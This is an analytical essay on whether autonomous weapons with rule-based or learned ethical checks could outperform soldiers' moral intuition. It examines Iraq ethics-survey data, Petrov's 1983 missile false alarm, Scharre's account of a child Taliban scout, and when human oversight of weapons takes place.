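The survey was the fourth in a series on the mental health of American troops in Iraq (Mental Health Advisory Team, 2006). The team worked from 28 August to 3 October 2006 (Department of Defense, *Mental Health Advisory Team IV Findings*, 2008). Its three members questioned 1,320 soldiers and 447 Marines and also held group discussions (Harben, *Mental Health Advisory Team IV Findings Released*, 2007). To improve training, commanders in Iraq had asked the team to look at ethical behaviour, which no earlier survey in the series had covered.

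About 10% of the soldiers and Marines reported mistreating non-combatants, which the team defined as unnecessarily damaging or destroying Iraqi property, or unnecessarily hitting or kicking a non-combatant.

The answers about attitudes drew a stronger reaction. Only 47% of soldiers and 38% of Marines agreed that all non-combatants should be treated with dignity and respect, and Human Rights First noted that 17% of each group thought all non-combatants should be treated as insurgents. The Los Angeles Times' *Long tours in Iraq may be a minefield for mental health* reported that 41% of soldiers and 44% of Marines would allow torture to save a comrade's life. General David Petraeus, the American commander in Iraq, responded in a letter to the troops that "[a]dherence to our values distinguishes us from our enemy," as quoted in the U.S. Army's *Gen. Petraeus Urges Troops to Adhere to Ethical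 Standards*.

Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues, most of them Army doctors and psychologists, later published more detail on the soldiers' answers in *Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment* (2011). Thirty-seven percent of the soldiers said they had insulted or cursed non-combatants to their faces, 13% had damaged property unnecessarily and 6% had hit or kicked someone unnecessarily. Eleven percent said that members of their unit "modified" the rules of engagement to accomplish the mission, and 6% said that members ignored them. Only 36% said they would report a comrade for mistreating a non-combatant, and 44% would report one for injuring or killing an innocent person.

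These figures don't quite fit the first announcements. It is hard to see how 13% of soldiers could have damaged property if only about 10% of all troops had done either kind of harm, so "one in ten" is best taken as a rough figure. HuffPost also reported at the time that just over half of soldiers would report a comrade for killing or wounding a civilian.

### What the answers can show about intuition

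Howard relies heavily on this survey. In *In Defense of (Virtuous) Autonomous Systems*, he calls three things "staggering": the number of war crimes that American troops admitted, the number they saw but did not report, and their ignorance of what a war crime is. Given these findings, he considers Arkin's promise of a more moral robot much more plausible than it first sounds.

The published questions do not support so strong a reading. Some of what the troops admitted, such as beating a civilian, may well have been criminal, but a yes to the property question could also have meant that a nervous squad kicked in a door without good reason. As for ignorance, 30% of the soldiers in one brigade surveyed in 2007 said they had faced ethical situations in which they did not know how to respond. A soldier can know what a war crime is and still not know what to do about a hostile crowd.

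The survey is an even weaker guide to soldiers' intuitions because it doesn't distinguish between a gut check that failed and one that the soldier ignored. A soldier who kicks a prisoner may have felt nothing wrong, or he may have felt that it was wrong and done it anyway.

The wording of the questions makes this worse. Warner and colleagues explain that they made the phrase "when it was not necessary" somewhat subjective to encourage honest answers. But a soldier who reports such violence is admitting that it was unnecessary, so his moral judgment was working at least by the time he filled in the form. The questions probably miss some of the soldiers with the worst intuitions, because a soldier who thinks every kick was necessary can honestly answer "never".

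The Department of Defense told Congress that nobody had established that mental-health problems cause ethical violations. It thought it more likely that troops sometimes do things in combat that later leave them with guilt, remorse or even significant depression. If so, many of them feel guilt too late for it to prevent the act.

The attitude questions are also a poor measure of intuition. A soldier can consider a general principle such as "All noncombatants should be treated with dignity and respect" at leisure, whereas moral intuition is a quick reaction to a particular person. A soldier who rejects the principle, perhaps because a man in civilian clothes shot at him last week, may still be unable to hit an old woman, and one who accepts it may hit her when he is angry. Some of the soldiers who did not agree may also have been neutral rather than opposed. The following year's survey, at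 least, measured attitudes to reporting on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", which allows a neutral answer.

The results are still worrying, because an army whose members doubt civilians' dignity that much can hardly rely on their moral intuition to protect civilians. But the results are evidence about both conduct and belief, and Arkin's argument is mostly about conduct.

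### Anger, fear and loyalty

Psychologists often distinguish fast thinking from slow thinking. Fast thinking is automatic and nearly effortless, like noticing that a friend on the phone sounds tired. Slow thinking is deliberate and takes attention, like filling in a tax form. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) uses this distinction to explain how intuition goes wrong. The paper is about professional judgment in general, not moral judgment, but a gut check is plainly fast thinking, so much of the paper seems to apply to it.

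Fast thinking supplies an answer, and slow thinking can check it but often doesn't. For example, if a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, most people immediately think the ball costs 10 cents. The right answer is 5 cents, and about half of the students at top American universities get it wrong, although checking takes only a moment. Checking is harder for someone already busy with another demanding task, as a soldier under fire is.

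People who think fast also tend to replace a hard question with an easier one. When asked to guess a student's grades from the age at which she learned to read, they pick grades that are as impressive as her early reading. A soldier at a roadblock could do the same. He needs to judge whether a driver is dangerous, but he might instead judge whether the driver looks like the men who attacked his friends, and believe he has judged the danger.

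The Iraq survey gives some support to the idea that anger matters. Harben reports that troops with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to mistreat non-combatants as those with low levels. The same was true of troops who had seen heavy combat and those who screened positive for a mental-health problem. These three groups overlap a good deal, so the comparison cannot show which factor caused the mistreatment.

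Warner and colleagues used answers that 421 soldiers gave in 2008 to try to separate post-traumatic stress disorder from combat experience as predictors of mistreating non-combatants. Soldiers who screened positive for the disorder had about four times the odds of mistreatment, but this difference disappeared after adjustment for combat experience and other factors. Combat experience was the only clear predictor left. Soldiers rated how often they had experienced events such as an ambush or the sight of dead Americans, and each extra point on the 45-point scale raised the odds of mistreatment by about 7%. Soldiers who spent more than 20 hours a week outside the base scored about 11 points higher than the rest, which would roughly double their odds.

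Only 28 soldiers in this analysis had mistreated anyone, so the numbers are uncertain. Soldiers in heavy combat may also have more chances to do harm, since a clerk who stays on base meets few civilians. Still, the finding fits many veterans' descriptions of uncontrollable rage after losing a close friend.

There is less evidence about fatigue. The Christian Science Monitor's *Report highlights effects of repeat deployments on US soldiers* quotes a newspaper summary of the survey, saying that repeated and extended tours increase anger and make troops more likely to lash out at civilians. In the 2007 survey, soldiers who had been in Iraq longer reported more unethical behaviour and were less willing to report a comrade. But time in Iraq brings grief and combat as well as tiredness, so fatigue may not explain the difference.

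Fear is different, because a frightened soldier may be right to put self-defence first, as Howard grants. A robot can risk waiting, but this does not show that the soldier's moral intuition was bad.

Loyalty seems to cause harm after a wrongful act, when soldiers decide whether to report it. Most soldiers would not report a comrade even for killing an innocent person, though many of them presumably know that such a killing is wrong. Loyalty is also one of the seven Army values, so a soldier who follows his gut check and stays silent may wrongly feel that he is doing the right thing.

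### When experience makes an intuition reliable

Kahneman and Klein came to the subject from opposite sides. Kahneman had spent his career showing that intuitive judgments are often wrong, and Klein had studied fire commanders who made good decisions in seconds without comparing options. They expected to disagree and mostly didn't. They concluded that a person can develop a reliable intuition only under two conditions:

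1. The environment is regular enough that some cues really do go with some outcomes.
2. The person has long practice in it, with feedback that is quick and clear.

Nurses in newborn intensive care meet both conditions. Some could tell that a baby had a dangerous infection before blood tests showed it, though at first they could not explain how. Stock pickers do not meet the first condition, because any reliable sign that a share will rise would already have raised its price. Larrick and Feiler's *Expertise in Decision Making* describes a clear consensus among researchers that expertise in decisions emerges only under specifiable conditions.

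Combat meets the first condition better than one might expect. Kahneman and Klein describe warfare and poker as very uncertain but still regular, because the best moves reliably improve the chance of success. An experienced sergeant can therefore learn to sense an ambush, and he usually finds out soon if he has misjudged a quiet street.

Many soldiers' lack of practice is a bigger problem. The fire commanders had more than a decade of experience, but in the brigade that Warner and colleagues studied, about half of the soldiers were on their first deployment, and more than four in ten were 25 or younger.

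Soldiers get even worse feedback on their moral judgments. A soldier who wrongly trusts a driver carrying a bomb finds out at once when it explodes. But if he shoots a driver for failing to see a signal, he may learn only that the car had no bomb, and his friends will probably tell him that he had no choice. Because he learns about the danger of trusting people much faster and more brutally than about the harm of distrusting them, his intuitions are likely to drift towards suspicion.

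In some environments, people learn the wrong lesson from experience. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who seemed able to predict which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked each hunch by feeling the patient's tongue, and because he did not wash his hands, he gave them the disease. Similarly, a patrol that treats every villager as an insurgent could turn villagers against it and then take their hostility as proof that it was right.

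Kahneman and Klein also found that professionals are usually expert in only part of their work. An auditor may be excellent with unpaid invoices but poor at spotting fraud. Likewise, the sergeant's skill at sensing danger may not make him good at judging how much force is justified against a frightened crowd. He will find it hard to tell which of his intuitions come from skill, because they feel the same as those that don't, and confidence is a poor guide to accuracy.

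This last point counts more against a gut check that relies on a feeling that all is well than against one that relies on unease. Kahneman and Klein think that real experts are good at noticing when a situation doesn't fit the usual pattern, which supports the West Point handout's use of unease as a warning. They give no comparable support to a feeling that all is well, because people feel that way about their mistakes too. The test in the *Soldier's Guide*, as others describe it, relies on this feeling.

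### Ninety minutes of training

If poor feedback is part of the problem, better feedback should help. After the 2007 survey found about as much misconduct as the 2006 one, an American commander in Iraq ordered ethics training for every soldier in his division. Senior leaders taught the leaders below them, who then taught their own subordinates. In sessions of 60 to 90 minutes, small groups watched short clips from films such as *Platoon* and *Black Hawk Down* and discussed with their own leaders what the soldiers on screen should have done.

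Warner and colleagues compared anonymous answers from one brigade before the training with answers from the same brigade about three months after it.

| Answer | Before (397 soldiers) | After (421 soldiers) |
|---|---|---|
| Damaged property unnecessarily | 13.6% | 5.0% |
| Hit or kicked a non-combatant unnecessarily | 6.1% | 3.3% |
| Saw a comrade mistreat a non-combatant | 8.6% | 2.9% |
| Met ethical situations without knowing how to respond | 30.0% | 11.2% |
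| Would report a comrade for mistreating a non-combatant | 36.0% | 58.9% |
| Would allow torture to save a soldier's life | 38.8% | 27.3% |

All of these changes except the fall in hitting and kicking were statistically significant. They are also encouraging because the soldiers had seen more combat by the second survey, which should have made their behaviour worse. But the study had no comparison group without the training, and soldiers who have just heard their commander condemn misconduct may be less willing to admit to it, even anonymously. The fall in the number who reported seeing a comrade misbehave is a bit more convincing, since soldiers can answer that question without admitting to misconduct of their own.

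Some of the improvement probably came from knowing the rules and what leaders expected, rather than from better intuition. The cause hardly matters for Arkin's argument. If an hour or so of discussion can reduce misconduct by anywhere near this much, the soldiers in the 2006 survey are a low standard for a machine to meet.

### Soldiers who stop other soldiers

The same data contain some evidence for the critics' more favorable view of soldiers. Before the training, 34 soldiers in the sample had seen a comrade mistreat a non-combatant, and 20 said they had stopped a comrade from doing so. After the training, 12 had seen mistreatment and 12 said they had stopped it. The numbers are tiny, and nobody can match the answers to particular incidents, but they suggest that stepping in was fairly common among soldiers who had reason to. A soldier who would never report a friend to an officer may well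 still stop him.

Gut feeling should not get all the credit for this, because some of these soldiers may have been thinking of the rules or of the trouble the squad would be in. But it happens fast, between people who know each other, so unease very likely plays some part.

Surveys also miss most of what a good gut check does. When a soldier feels uneasy and lowers his rifle, there is no incident to record, while his failures can end up in the statistics or in court. Arkin's governor reports the rule that led it to block an attack, so an engineer can count its successes. Any comparison that relies on recorded misconduct will therefore make human restraint look weaker than it is.

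Even so, this restraint is not dependable, as the massacre at My Lai showed. How far it can be trusted depends on how often people hold back when they should, which the survey cannot show.

### Better than which soldier?

Howard sums up Arkin's standard as performing better than the average human soldier. The standard has much in its favor, since it would be strange to reject a weapon that killed fewer innocent people merely because it still killed some. But it depends heavily on what "average" means.

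Roughly nine in ten of the troops surveyed reported no unnecessary violence against people or property. If "the average soldier" means the typical soldier, he reported none, and a machine could at best equal him. Arkin presumably uses "average" to mean the total harm a force does divided by its number of soldiers. A small minority may account for most of that harm, in which case an army could also reduce it by finding those soldiers and sending them home.

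The survey's sample was also unrepresentative of average troops because, according to HuffPost, officials chose units that had seen the most combat. Those units may be the right comparison for a weapon meant for heavy fighting, but they are the wrong one for a robot that guards a depot.

The survey's results also can't be compared directly with a robot's error rate, because the survey counts people who misbehaved at least once, whereas engineers usually measure a machine's errors per decision. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 soldiers each deal with civilians 500 times during a tour, and that 100 of them each hit someone once. A survey would find that 10% of the soldiers had mistreated a civilian, although this happened in only one encounter in 5,000. A robot that wrongly harmed someone in one encounter in 1,000 might sound far better than "10%", but it would do so five times as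 often as the soldiers. The real numbers could favour the robot.

The survey also covers acts, such as cursing at people or kicking them, that a robot would have no reason to commit. The worry about an autonomous weapon is that it will kill the wrong person, and none of the published questions covers whether a soldier has done that. The survey therefore gives no human error rate for the one act that the weapon would take over.

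In October 2015 American forces attacked a Doctors Without Borders hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan. Howard argues that a drone built to Arkin's design would not have fired on it, because its memory would typically hold the coordinates of protected buildings. That is plausible if somebody had loaded the right coordinates. But engineers could put the same check on a crewed aircraft, so the example supports Arkin's software without showing that anyone should remove the crew.

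Human error alone does not show that a machine would do better. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in medicine and psychology, that compared human judgments with those of simple formulas or other mechanical methods. The mechanical methods did better in 63 studies, the humans did better in 8, and the other 65 showed no real difference. That record gives Arkin some support. But building a good formula requires many similar cases, a reliable measure of the right answer, and conditions that are unlikely to change. In combat, an enemy works hard to change the conditions, and the hardest moral cases have no agreed answer.

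A fair test would give soldiers and weapons the same missions, sensor data and rules. Some of the soldiers would have had recent ethics training, and some would have a version of the governor to warn them. The missions should include lawful attacks that most decent people would refuse, since a weapon could do well on a test made up only of illegal attacks just by following legal rules. Judges would score each decision without knowing whether a person or a machine had made it, and they would count correct decisions to hold fire as well as wrong decisions to shoot. The simulator that Diller and colleagues built for a drone could supply part of the test.

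A simulator could not reproduce the fear soldiers feel in combat or the loss of a friend. Soldiers in a simulator are calmer than soldiers in Iraq, so the test would overstate how well they perform in combat. It would also overstate the performance of a weapon that had never faced an enemy trying to fool it. Field trials would be more realistic, but to run them an army would have to deploy the weapon before it knew whether the weapon was any better than its soldiers.

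## What a gut check does in cases the rules do not foresee

A weapon can obey all its rules and still do something terrible, because the people who wrote them did not foresee the situation. Defenders of the gut check say a person on the spot can notice the problem in time. Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger who later led the Pentagon team that wrote the first US military policy on autonomous weapons, tells two relevant stories. In one, a Soviet officer disbelieves a warning of nuclear attack. In the other, Scharre's own team watches a small girl scouting for the Taliban.

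The stories support different claims. The Soviet officer had to work out whether missiles were coming, and if he had known the answer, he would have known what to report. Scharre's team would still have had to decide whether to shoot the girl even if they had known everything about her.

### The missile warning of 1983

On the night of 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at the command centre for the Soviet Union's early-warning satellites. In the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013), he recalls that a siren howled and a big red screen showed the word "launch". The computer rated the alert's reliability as "highest". It then reported four more missiles, one after another, and the message changed to "missile strike".

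Petrov's instructions were to go by the computer. Radar operators told him they had detected no missiles, but under the protocol they were only a support service. His crew found nothing wrong when they checked the equipment and software, although the satellite's pictures did not show a launch either. Petrov phoned army headquarters, reported a malfunction and waited. After 23 minutes nothing had exploded, so he knew he had been right. The satellite had registered sunlight on the tops of clouds as missile launches, and the program that should have filtered out such reflections had failed.

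"I had a funny feeling in my gut," Petrov later said, as quoted by the American-funded broadcaster RFE/RL. But he also had good reasons to doubt the alert. *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025) draws some of them from his own account. A surprise attack seemed unlikely, even in that tense autumn, and if the Americans did attack, they would send far more than five missiles. The satellite system had entered service only nine months earlier, and false alarms were known to happen. Petrov also told the BBC that the alert was suspiciously clear. A target had to pass 28 or 29 checks, and he doubted that one could pass them all under those conditions.

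All of these are reasons to think no missiles were coming. His gut feeling was probably a quick summary of them, the kind of unease about an odd pattern that Kahneman and Klein think experts can learn to feel.

Morality came into it because the evidence did not settle the matter. Petrov put the odds at 50-50. Let *p* be the probability that the attack was real, *M* the harm of dismissing a real attack, and *F* the harm of confirming a false one. Calling the alarm false does less expected harm if

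(1 − *p*) × *F* > *p* × *M*.

At even odds this reduces to *F* > *M*, so the right report depends only on which mistake would be worse. Petrov presumably didn't calculate this, and he gave the odds thirty years later. But he understood the stakes, and Scharre thinks an automated system would not have. A programmer could give the machine values for *F* and *M* so that its decisions at least reflected the stakes, but somebody would still have to choose those values in advance, as somebody has to fill in Arkin's grid.

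Podvig, who runs a research project on Russian nuclear forces, thinks a catastrophe was extremely unlikely, although Petrov's report is popularly credited with preventing a nuclear war (Russian Nuclear Forces Project, 2022). The alarm had apparently gone up the chain of command automatically, and officers at several higher levels would probably have recognised it as false without Petrov. Soviet plans also called for waiting until nuclear weapons had exploded on Soviet soil before launching any missiles. At most, the leadership would have issued a preliminary command, which makes a launch order possible but does not launch anything. Podvig still praises Petrov, who could not have known how things would turn out, for having the courage to contradict a system whose designers were proud that computers made the assessment.

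Petrov believed that the other officers on his team, who had been trained to obey orders, would have passed the warning on as real. If so, the human check depended on who was on duty. An earlier malfunction suggests that Soviet officers were more sceptical than he thought. In the mid-1970s, about thirty command centres of the Soviet rocket forces received an automatic order to go on combat alert. According to Podvig, only one obeyed, and the rest recognised the order as a mistake.

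Scharre says on the 80,000 Hours podcast that an automated system in the same position would have done whatever its programmers had told it to do. It would not necessarily have taken into account that the satellite was new, or that a country would have little reason to start a nuclear war with five missiles. The interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, replies that language models seem able to reason about such things. "They might, maybe," Scharre says, but he doubts that they would do it reliably. Nobody has data on real surprise nuclear attacks to train or test them on.

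The same is true of people, since no officer has ever practised on a real nuclear attack. Soviet officers did have plenty of experience with faulty equipment, but a machine could learn from records of that too. Scharre himself suggests training a system to produce arguments that an alarm is false, for example that somebody has left a training tape running. Such a system might have helped in January 1978, when the commander of a Soviet radar site ran his computer in training mode to impress a visiting official. Every higher command centre received a warning of a missile attack from China, and the army command centre cancelled the warning about seven minutes before the supposed impact.

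### The girl with the goats

Scharre told the other story in a talk, the Carnegie Council's *Army of None* (2018). His sniper team had climbed a mountain near the Pakistani border at night to look for Taliban fighters crossing into Afghanistan. Burt (2018) dates the mission to 2004 in *Book review*. When the sun rose, the team found it had very little cover. Freethink, an online magazine, reports from Scharre's book that a farmer spotted them. Scharre told the magazine that the team then expected fighters to attack.

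Instead, a girl of about five or six came out of the village with two goats. She walked in a long circle around the team, looking at the soldiers while they looked at her. They heard the chirp of a radio and realised she was reporting their position. Soon after she left, Taliban fighters arrived. The gunfight brought out the whole village, and the team eventually had to leave.

Afterwards the soldiers discussed what they would do next time. They thought they might catch the person and search for a radio, so they would at least know whether to expect an attack. Nobody suggested shooting the girl. Scharre says shooting her would have been legal, because the laws of war set no minimum age for a combatant and she was taking part in the fighting by scouting for the enemy. He still thinks it would have been wrong because, as he sees it, she was too young to know better, somebody had forced her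 into the job, and she did not want to be part of the war.

Scharre's account of the law may be open to dispute, but the story's point holds as long as there is some lawful killing that a decent soldier would refuse, and it would be surprising if there were none. It matters more when the soldiers realised she had a radio. Burt writes that they realised it while she was circling them, but Scharre said in his talk that they realised it "later". If they did not yet know, they did not knowingly spare an enemy scout that morning. In that case, the better evidence of their moral judgment is their discussion afterwards, when they did know and still nobody brought up shooting her.

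This differs from the gut check that the Army's trainers describe, because these soldiers never put shooting the girl on their list of options. Software that plans by searching every permitted option would include it, and something would then have to remove it.

Scharre tells 80,000 Hours about another incident that is much closer to Petrov's case. On a different patrol, he lost sight of an Afghan man who had been walking towards his team. He climbed to a spot above the man and heard him talking, perhaps to other fighters or into a radio. Scharre had his rifle ready and was deciding whether to shoot when the man began to sing. He relaxed at once, because a scout reporting by radio would be unlikely to sing. Scharre watched a little longer and then left.

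In both of Scharre's encounters the goat herder lived, but only the singing man was harmless. His song was evidence about who he was. A machine with a microphone could in principle use that evidence, although its designers would have to build in some representation of why singing mattered. Better evidence about the girl would have strengthened the legal case for shooting her. A drone that could detect radio signals might have identified her as a scout, and so met the conditions for an attack, sooner than the Rangers did.

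### What a weapon with written rules would do

The table applies four tests like those used in Army ethics training to the girl's case. The hypothetical weapon, like Arkin's, fires only if no prohibition applies and an order requires the attack.

| Test | The Rangers | The weapon |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | The law allows them to shoot, on Scharre's reading, but does not oblige them to | No prohibition applies once it classifies her as an enemy scout |
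| Effects | Shooting her gains little, since the village already knows where they are; letting her go may bring fighters | Her death is the purpose of the attack, so limits on collateral damage do not protect her |
| Circumstances | She is about five, somebody probably sent her, and they could catch and search her | These count only if someone has written a condition about them |
| Gut check | Nobody even proposes shooting her | It has no such test |
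| Result | They let her go | It fires if its orders require attacks on scouts, and otherwise holds fire |

Scharre says that a machine programmed to comply with the laws of war "would have killed this little girl." That is too strong, because the law permits many attacks that it does not require. A weapon ordered to attack only convoys would have left her alone, and also a grown man with the same radio who was directing mortar fire onto the team. A weapon whose orders covered enemy scouts would have killed both. Her age would have made no difference in either case.

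An engineer could close this gap by adding one more rule, that the weapon must never fire on a child. She probably should, and every weapon with the software could have the rule within days, much faster than armies can correct soldiers' intuitions. But an enemy who learned of the rule would have a reason to send more children up the mountain, and the weapon would need to tell a twelve-year-old girl from a small woman at a distance.

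The rule also doesn't quite capture why shooting the girl would have been wrong. If the scout were a terrified old man whose grandson the Taliban were holding hostage, many soldiers would be reluctant to shoot him too, but the rule about children would not cover him. The engineer might then use Scharre's reasons to write a rule against attacking anyone forced to take part. But this would protect most conscripts, whom armies have always thought it permissible to shoot. Scharre's judgment about the girl seems more reliable than any general principle drawn from his explanation of it. As McDowell predicted, each new version of the code meets a case that it gets wrong.

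Officers deal with unforeseen cases partly by giving vague orders. Scharre's example is an order that soldiers may use force to defend themselves but must not start a war. A person can act on that order without being told exactly where self-defence ends, but a weapon that compares true-or-false statements with a list of prohibitions cannot apply it until somebody turns it into more precise rules.

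A system trained on human moral judgments, however, would very likely call shooting the girl wrong if someone described the scene accurately, because hardly anyone thinks otherwise. Scharre considers the case relatively simple. The case is a strong objection to a weapon that relies only on written rules, but an equally strong objection to a weapon with a learned veto would need a harder case that the veto gets wrong.

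### What a veto stops by mistake

Any veto, human or machine, will sometimes stop an acceptable attack. A hypothetical example shows why this may happen more often than the check's accuracy suggests.

Suppose that a weapon's written rules would allow 1,000 engagements, of which 20 are wrong and 980 are acceptable. Before each one there is a final check, which stops 60% of the wrong engagements and 5% of the acceptable ones:

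- wrong engagements stopped: 0.60 × 20 = 12
- acceptable engagements stopped: 0.05 × 980 = 49

The check stops 12 of the 20 wrong attacks, and the other eight go ahead. It also stops 49 acceptable attacks, so only about one in five of the 61 attacks it stops are wrong. This share is low mainly because wrong attacks are rare, so even a small error rate among the acceptable ones produces many needless stops.

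The proportion of justified stops depends heavily on the setting. If 200 of the 1,000 engagements were wrong, as might happen with careless rules in a crowded city, the same check would stop 120 wrong attacks and 40 acceptable ones, so three stops in four would be justified. An army that tested the check in an empty desert might discard it as a nuisance, although it would be valuable in the city.

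Whether the check is worth having also depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. In the original example, it prevents 12 wrong attacks but causes 49 needless stops, so it does more good than harm if a wrong attack is, on average, more than about four times as bad as a needless stop (49 ÷ 12 ≈ 4.1). A wrong attack that kills a family is easily that much worse than a needless stop that lets a supply truck get away, but it may not be that much worse than a needless stop that lets a missile hit a ship.

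The same arithmetic applies to a sergeant's unease and to a piece of software. A commander who sees four needless stops for every good one will be tempted to switch the software off, and a sergeant with the same record may learn to ignore his unease. So the fact that most of a machine's stops are mistakes is an objection to giving it a veto only if a person's veto would do better.

Nobody knows whether it would, because nobody has measured these rates for soldiers. Famous cases don't help, because people admire Petrov's gut feeling for turning out to be right, and would hardly admire an officer who had the same feeling about a real attack. Software is easier to measure, since engineers can run it on thousands of recorded cases and count its mistakes, if people agree on which attacks were wrong. Engineers can also make it more or less cautious by changing a number.

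### Holding fire in unfamiliar situations

An engineer who cannot list the cases in which a permitted attack would be wrong might still program the weapon to stop whenever a scene is unlike anything in its training data. AI researchers call this out-of-distribution detection. One common method uses the network that already recognises targets. Such a network converts each image into a list of numbers, and images that it treats as similar get similar lists. The method goes roughly like this:

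1. Engineers run the training images through the network and record the average value of each number in the list, μᵢ (mu), and how much it typically varies, σᵢ (sigma).
2. In the field, the network converts a new scene into its own list of numbers, *z*ᵢ.
3. The software measures how far the new list is from the average: *d*² = Σ (*z*ᵢ − μᵢ)² / σᵢ², where Σ means adding up the result for every number in the list. Dividing by σᵢ² makes a difference count for more where the training images hardly varied.
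4. If *d* is above a set limit, the weapon holds fire, however confident the network is about the target.

Engineers usually keep a separate average for each kind of object, such as trucks and tanks. They can set the limit by running ordinary scenes through the system and choosing the value that 5% of them exceed. If the 980 acceptable engagements in the invented example resembled those scenes, the weapon would needlessly hold fire in about 49 of them.

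But the engineers cannot choose how many of the 20 wrong attacks the limit will catch, because that depends on whether wrong attacks look unusual. If they look just like acceptable ones, the check will stop 5% of them too, or one attack instead of 12.

This method suits Petrov's case fairly well. Investigators reportedly found that the software had misread the satellite's signal in difficult lighting, and a check for unfamiliar inputs might have flagged that lighting as unlike the conditions engineers had designed the software for. The method suits the girl's case badly because children with goats are presumably an ordinary sight in the Afghan mountains, and a weapon with data from that war might not have flagged her as unfamiliar.

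Many unfamiliar things are harmless, such as the first snow of the winter or a truck in a new colour. Herbert's advice to naval officers treats novelty and a gut reaction as separate alerts, and a machine that detects only novelty can do only that part of the job. A novelty detector also misses false information that looks normal. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a computer system, VRYAN, to predict an American surprise attack from signs such as growing stocks in blood banks. According to Scharre, KGB agents had an incentive to file reports, so they fed it bogus data. A novelty detector would not have flagged invented reports in the usual format.

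Another method is to build two systems from different data and hold fire if they disagree. Scharre suggests a version of this for nuclear warning, modelled on the American practice of looking for a missile launch with two independent kinds of sensor, such as satellites and radar. Suppose two checks each have the invented error rates above and err independently. If one objection is enough to stop an attack, they stop about 17 of the 20 wrong attacks and 96 of the 980 acceptable ones. If both have to object, they stop about 7 wrong attacks and 2 acceptable ones. Real systems would probably make many of the same mistakes, because their designers would train them on similar wars, so a second check would help less than this.

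Holding fire is sometimes the safe choice. Scharre says the Harpy can circle over an area for up to two and a half hours, so it loses little by waiting a few minutes to look at a strange radar again. A gun defending a ship has only seconds, and if it waits, sailors may die. But firing at once can also kill friendly forces, as American Patriot air-defence batteries did in 2003. The limit therefore has to depend on the mission, and setting it means deciding how much danger to one's own side is acceptable to avoid a wrongful attack.

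Army officers have complained that the debate neglects this danger. The Strategy Bridge's *Guiding the Unknown* reports that Brian Michelson, an Army colonel who has written on military AI, asks whether it would be moral to limit weapons so much that more of one's own soldiers die. The question is fair, and Scharre's story shows the danger, since the team let the girl go and then had to fight the men who arrived later. But the soldiers did not conclude that they should have shot her. They looked for a better way to handle the next scout, and an armed drone cannot catch and search a child.

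A weapon may also hold fire much more often in war than its designers expect. The Strategy Bridge warns against assuming that software will handle noisy field conditions as well as it handled clean development data. A limit that stops 5% of acceptable attacks on a test range might stop 40% on the first day of a real war, when smoke and damaged equipment make everything look strange. The enemy could deliberately make the weapon hold fire even more often, for instance by covering trucks with brightly coloured sheets. Commanders would then be under pressure to raise the limit until the weapon fired again, and the weapon would go back to attacking whatever its written rules allowed, however strange the scene.

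## Whether a person can make the gut check for the weapon

A weapon that holds fire whenever a scene looks strange still needs someone to decide whether it may continue the attack. An army could instead leave the whole gut check to a person, who can feel the unease that a machine cannot. Few critics of autonomous weapons would object to that in principle, but the timing of the check matters a good deal. A commander can make it when authorising a mission, an operator when approving a target, and a supervisor while watching a weapon that has already chosen one.

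### What a person knows at each moment

Suppose a commander wants to send an armed drone over a river valley for two hours to destroy rocket launchers mounted on trucks. He decides the evening before, with a map, some intelligence reports and time to consult a lawyer or a sergeant who has patrolled the valley. He can shrink the search area, shorten the flight or cancel the mission, but he does not know which trucks will be on the road. News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) notes that people who use autonomous weapons in general may not know exactly what the weapons will strike, or when and where.

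Now suppose the drone needs an operator's approval before it fires. The next morning the operator receives a picture of a truck with long tubes on the back, which the software has labelled a rocket launcher. The truck is driving towards a wood, so she has about forty seconds to decide. The tubes look to her a bit like irrigation pipes. She can refuse, and perhaps find the truck again later, but she can't redesign the mission.

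In a third arrangement, she supervises ten such drones, and each attacks unless she stops it. When one marks the truck, she has six seconds to stop it, and she may be looking at another screen.

| | Authorising the mission | Approving a target | Supervising the weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the person knows | The area, the enemy and the kind of target | This truck, as the sensors show it | This truck, if she is watching the right screen |
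| Time available | Hours or days | Seconds or minutes, more if the target stays put | Often seconds |
| What can still change | The whole plan | Whether and when to attack this truck | Whether this attack goes ahead |
| If the person does nothing | The drone stays on the ground | The drone holds fire | The drone attacks |

The last row makes a large difference. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the drones propose 20 wrong attacks. The operator sees the problem in time in five cases, is still unsure when time runs out in ten, and notices nothing wrong in five. If the drones need her approval, 15 of the wrong attacks never happen, because the drones don't attack when she is unsure. If she is only supervising, she stops five, even though her moral intuition is equally good. But requiring approval also makes the drones miss every acceptable target she couldn't decide about in time.

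An operator who approves targets can apply the *Soldier's Guide* version of the gut check and withhold approval until the attack feels right. A supervisor can apply only the West Point version, in which unease is a reason to stop, because the weapon will attack unless she intervenes.

The commander's gut check differs from both because he reacts to a plan, not to a truck. He can't notice the pipes, but he may notice things the operator never could, such as that farmers in the valley lay pipes at this time of year, or that the last six missions there killed more farmers than rocket crews. Six seconds is hardly enough for the gut check as a test of character, but the commander has time to ask whether he is willing to be the officer who released this weapon.

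### What the Pentagon requires

US policy does not specify which of these moments counts. The main document is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, which replaced a 2012 version. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), the directive's definitions depend mainly on the operator's role in selecting targets. A weapon that selects its own targets is classified as autonomous even when a supervisor can override it. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that a person has selected.

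According to The Cove, an Australian Army website, the directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The phrase sets no minimum amount of time or information, and it doesn't require anyone to see the target.

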